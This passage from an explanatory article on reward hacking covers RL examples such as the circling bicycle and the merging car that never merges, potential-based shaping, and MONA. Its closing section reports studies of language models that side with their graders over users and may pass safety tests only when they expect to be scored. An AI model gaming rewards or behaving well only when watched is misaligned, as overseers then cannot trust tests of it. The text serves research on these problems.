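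A cart that leaves the track through learning error is not gaming its specification either, since it loses reward by leaving. The 2016 division does not cover this case, because the trained cart-pole agents were running without exploration in their ordinary environment, so neither unsafe exploration nor a change in conditions explains their failures.

A violation can even be part of what the designer intended. Suppose a designer considers one crash per million arrivals acceptable and sets the penalty accordingly. A car that crashes at this rate enters an unsafe state while following the optimal policy, but that policy reflects the designer's own trade-off. If the penalty were only a tenth of the reward for arriving, as in the earlier driving example, an optimal car would take risks that the designer never meant to accept. Crashes in the two cases might look identical on video, so telling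 them apart requires comparing the risk that is optimal under the reward with the risk that the designer would accept.

### Is the agent to blame?

One objection to the term is that "gaming" and "hacking" suggest cheating, when an agent built to maximise return has done its job by doing so. A student who copies homework, one of Krakovna and colleagues' comparisons, knows what the teacher wanted. But a mountain car agent receives a position, a velocity and a reward, none of which indicates that the designer wants the car to reach the flag.

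Krakovna and colleagues also attribute specification gaming to the design of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that for someone comparing algorithms on a video game, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign, because it has found a new way to achieve the stated objective.

The objection is right that the agent is not to blame. A team that blames the agent may train it for longer or switch to a better algorithm, and either change can make it exploit the reward more thoroughly. But designers still need a term that separates these violations from learning error, because the remedies are different. The term can be hard to apply because it describes how the behaviour relates to the designer's intention. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a surprising and celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, and they know of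 no objective way to separate bad surprises from good ones.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent may never find a distant goal by chance, so they used shaping, which means giving extra rewards along the way. In their first attempts, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start.

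An example with invented numbers shows why circling earned reward. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each metre of progress earns 1 point, and moving away from the goal loses no points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres back, so every lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, or 3.2 kilometres, the bicycle has earned about 1,020 points and is back where it started.

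The bicycle could exploit this reward more fully by riding most of the way to the goal, which would earn it nearly 1,000 points, and then circling there instead of near the start. An agent can therefore game its reward and still suffer from learning error.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem in the racing game Coast Runners. The boat received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

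Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are free of this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. A move from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, riding 60 metres closer then earns 60 points and riding 60 metres back loses 60, so a lap earns nothing overall.

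The general proof takes one line. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode terminates, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. In an endless episode with γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is the same. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change. The extra rewards can still help the agent learn because they arrive early. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing how the environment behaves, a designer cannot be sure that any other form of shaping will preserve the optimal policy.

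Because of the condition on terminal states, a bicycle receives the same total shaping reward whether it falls or reaches the goal, if γ = 1. Suppose it starts 1,000 metres from the goal and falls over 400 metres from it. It has collected 600 points of shaping reward by then, and it receives another 400 for the fall because the potential jumps from −400 to 0 when the episode terminates. A bicycle that reaches the goal also collects 1,000 points, so any reason to stay upright has to come from the original reward. The method removes loops that shaping would otherwise create, but it keeps any faults in the original reward, so if driving over the border was optimal before shaping, it is still optimal afterwards.

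### When better agents do worse

The agent that rode the bicycle in circles had not found the best way to exploit its reward, and a weaker agent might not have found the loop. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. The researchers built nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and measured each agent's return under the true reward. The agents' neural networks varied in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

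| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as agents grew? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
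| COVID-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

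In the clearest example, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway from a slip road, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the agent's car merges and all of them travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stays on the slip road and the other 19 travel at 22, the average is 20.9, so the agent earns more reward even though its car never completes the journey.

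The smaller agents in this task did what the designer wanted only because they failed to learn the policy with the higher proxy return. Their learning error hid a fault in the reward, so a good result from a less capable agent is weak evidence that the reward is sound. In cart-pole, by contrast, the better-trained agent had fewer violations, apparently because the best policy for its reward is also safe.

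For other results, whether the agent is gaming its specification depends on whose intentions count. In the glucose task, agents gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and those with larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who has to watch the bill, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger agents' treatment still cost more overall. A doctor who cared only about the patient's health would see this as an improvement and not as gaming.

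Network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied training length, action precision and observation quality. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although increasing network size had not produced this pattern.

Pan and colleagues found that even when an agent was hacking the proxy, the proxy and the true reward were usually still positively correlated across its episodes, so this failure isn't limited to bad proxies. The exception was the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed. They also found it difficult to detect the problem from behaviour. They compared each agent with a trusted policy, using several measures of how much the two differed. At best, a detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 89% of the time, compared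 with 50% for guessing, but every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal policy for the corrected proxy does at least as well as a reference policy under the true reward. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but not under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, however, extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a learned world model and can exploit its errors. Even if such an agent is restricted to finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy is not guaranteed to exist.

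### Replacing foresight with approval

Many loopholes take several steps to exploit and yield reward only at the end. An agent with a very short horizon would not learn to use them, but it would not learn much else either. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to avoid this problem by training the agent to maximise only the current step's reward, while an overseer supplies the foresight. That reward combines the ordinary reward with the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

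The delivery robot could break a barrier for a one-off penalty of 100 and then earn an extra 0.2 per step, which was optimal at γ = 0.999. Under *MONA*, the robot would be trained on the immediate penalty but not the later gain, so it would have no incentive to break the barrier unless the overseer approved of doing so. But a mountain car agent would also have no incentive to back up the left slope, because every action loses 1 point on the current step. The overseer would have to recognise that backing up is useful and reward it.

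The same change removes some protection against violations. In the slow-and-fast task, a long horizon made the slow action optimal because the agent would lose all its future reward after a violation. An agent that counts only the current step gains 0.2 by choosing the fast action, so the overseer's approval must favour the slow action by more than 0.2. The overseer must also foresee any delayed harm.

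*MONA* doesn't end reward hacking, because an agent can still take a single action that looks better to the overseer than it is. The paper argues that such single-step hacking is easier to deal with than a plan spread over many steps.

### Agents that know about their graders

Language models also learn from rewards, which may come from a program that checks their answers or from another model that grades them. Because language models can reason about their grader, researchers distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the circling boat to show the difference. The boat hacks its reward but doesn't seek it, because it has no concept of a grader. A language model might seek reward without hacking it, if it refrains from cheating on a test only because it expects the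 grader to notice.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this tendency by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents, one for each copy. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style while users wanted the opposite, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference above the user's.

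The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. As a check, the researchers measured another model before and after Redwood Research trained it to hack rewards. On one coding feature, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

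This may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the forum writer vigji tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training and others don't. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, from a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at first, if the training is varied enough. This is plausible because a model trained in many environments can earn reward in all of them by working out what the grader rewards, while a trick that works in only one environment earns reward only there.

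The comparison of returns applies to language models as well as to small control tasks. If unintended behaviour earns more than intended behaviour, further training can strengthen it, as it did for Pan and colleagues' merging car. This is harder to check in a language model, because working out the optimal policy and listing the unsafe states is practical for cart-pole but not for a model that writes software.

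Safety tests are also harder to interpret when a model can respond to information about its graders. A frozen cart-pole policy always pushes the same way in a given state, whether or not anyone is scoring it, and would still do so if someone rewrote the reward function. The late version of o3, however, changed its behaviour after reading about its graders. A model like that may pass a safety test because it predicts that a grader will reward safe behaviour, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it will act when it predicts no grader.
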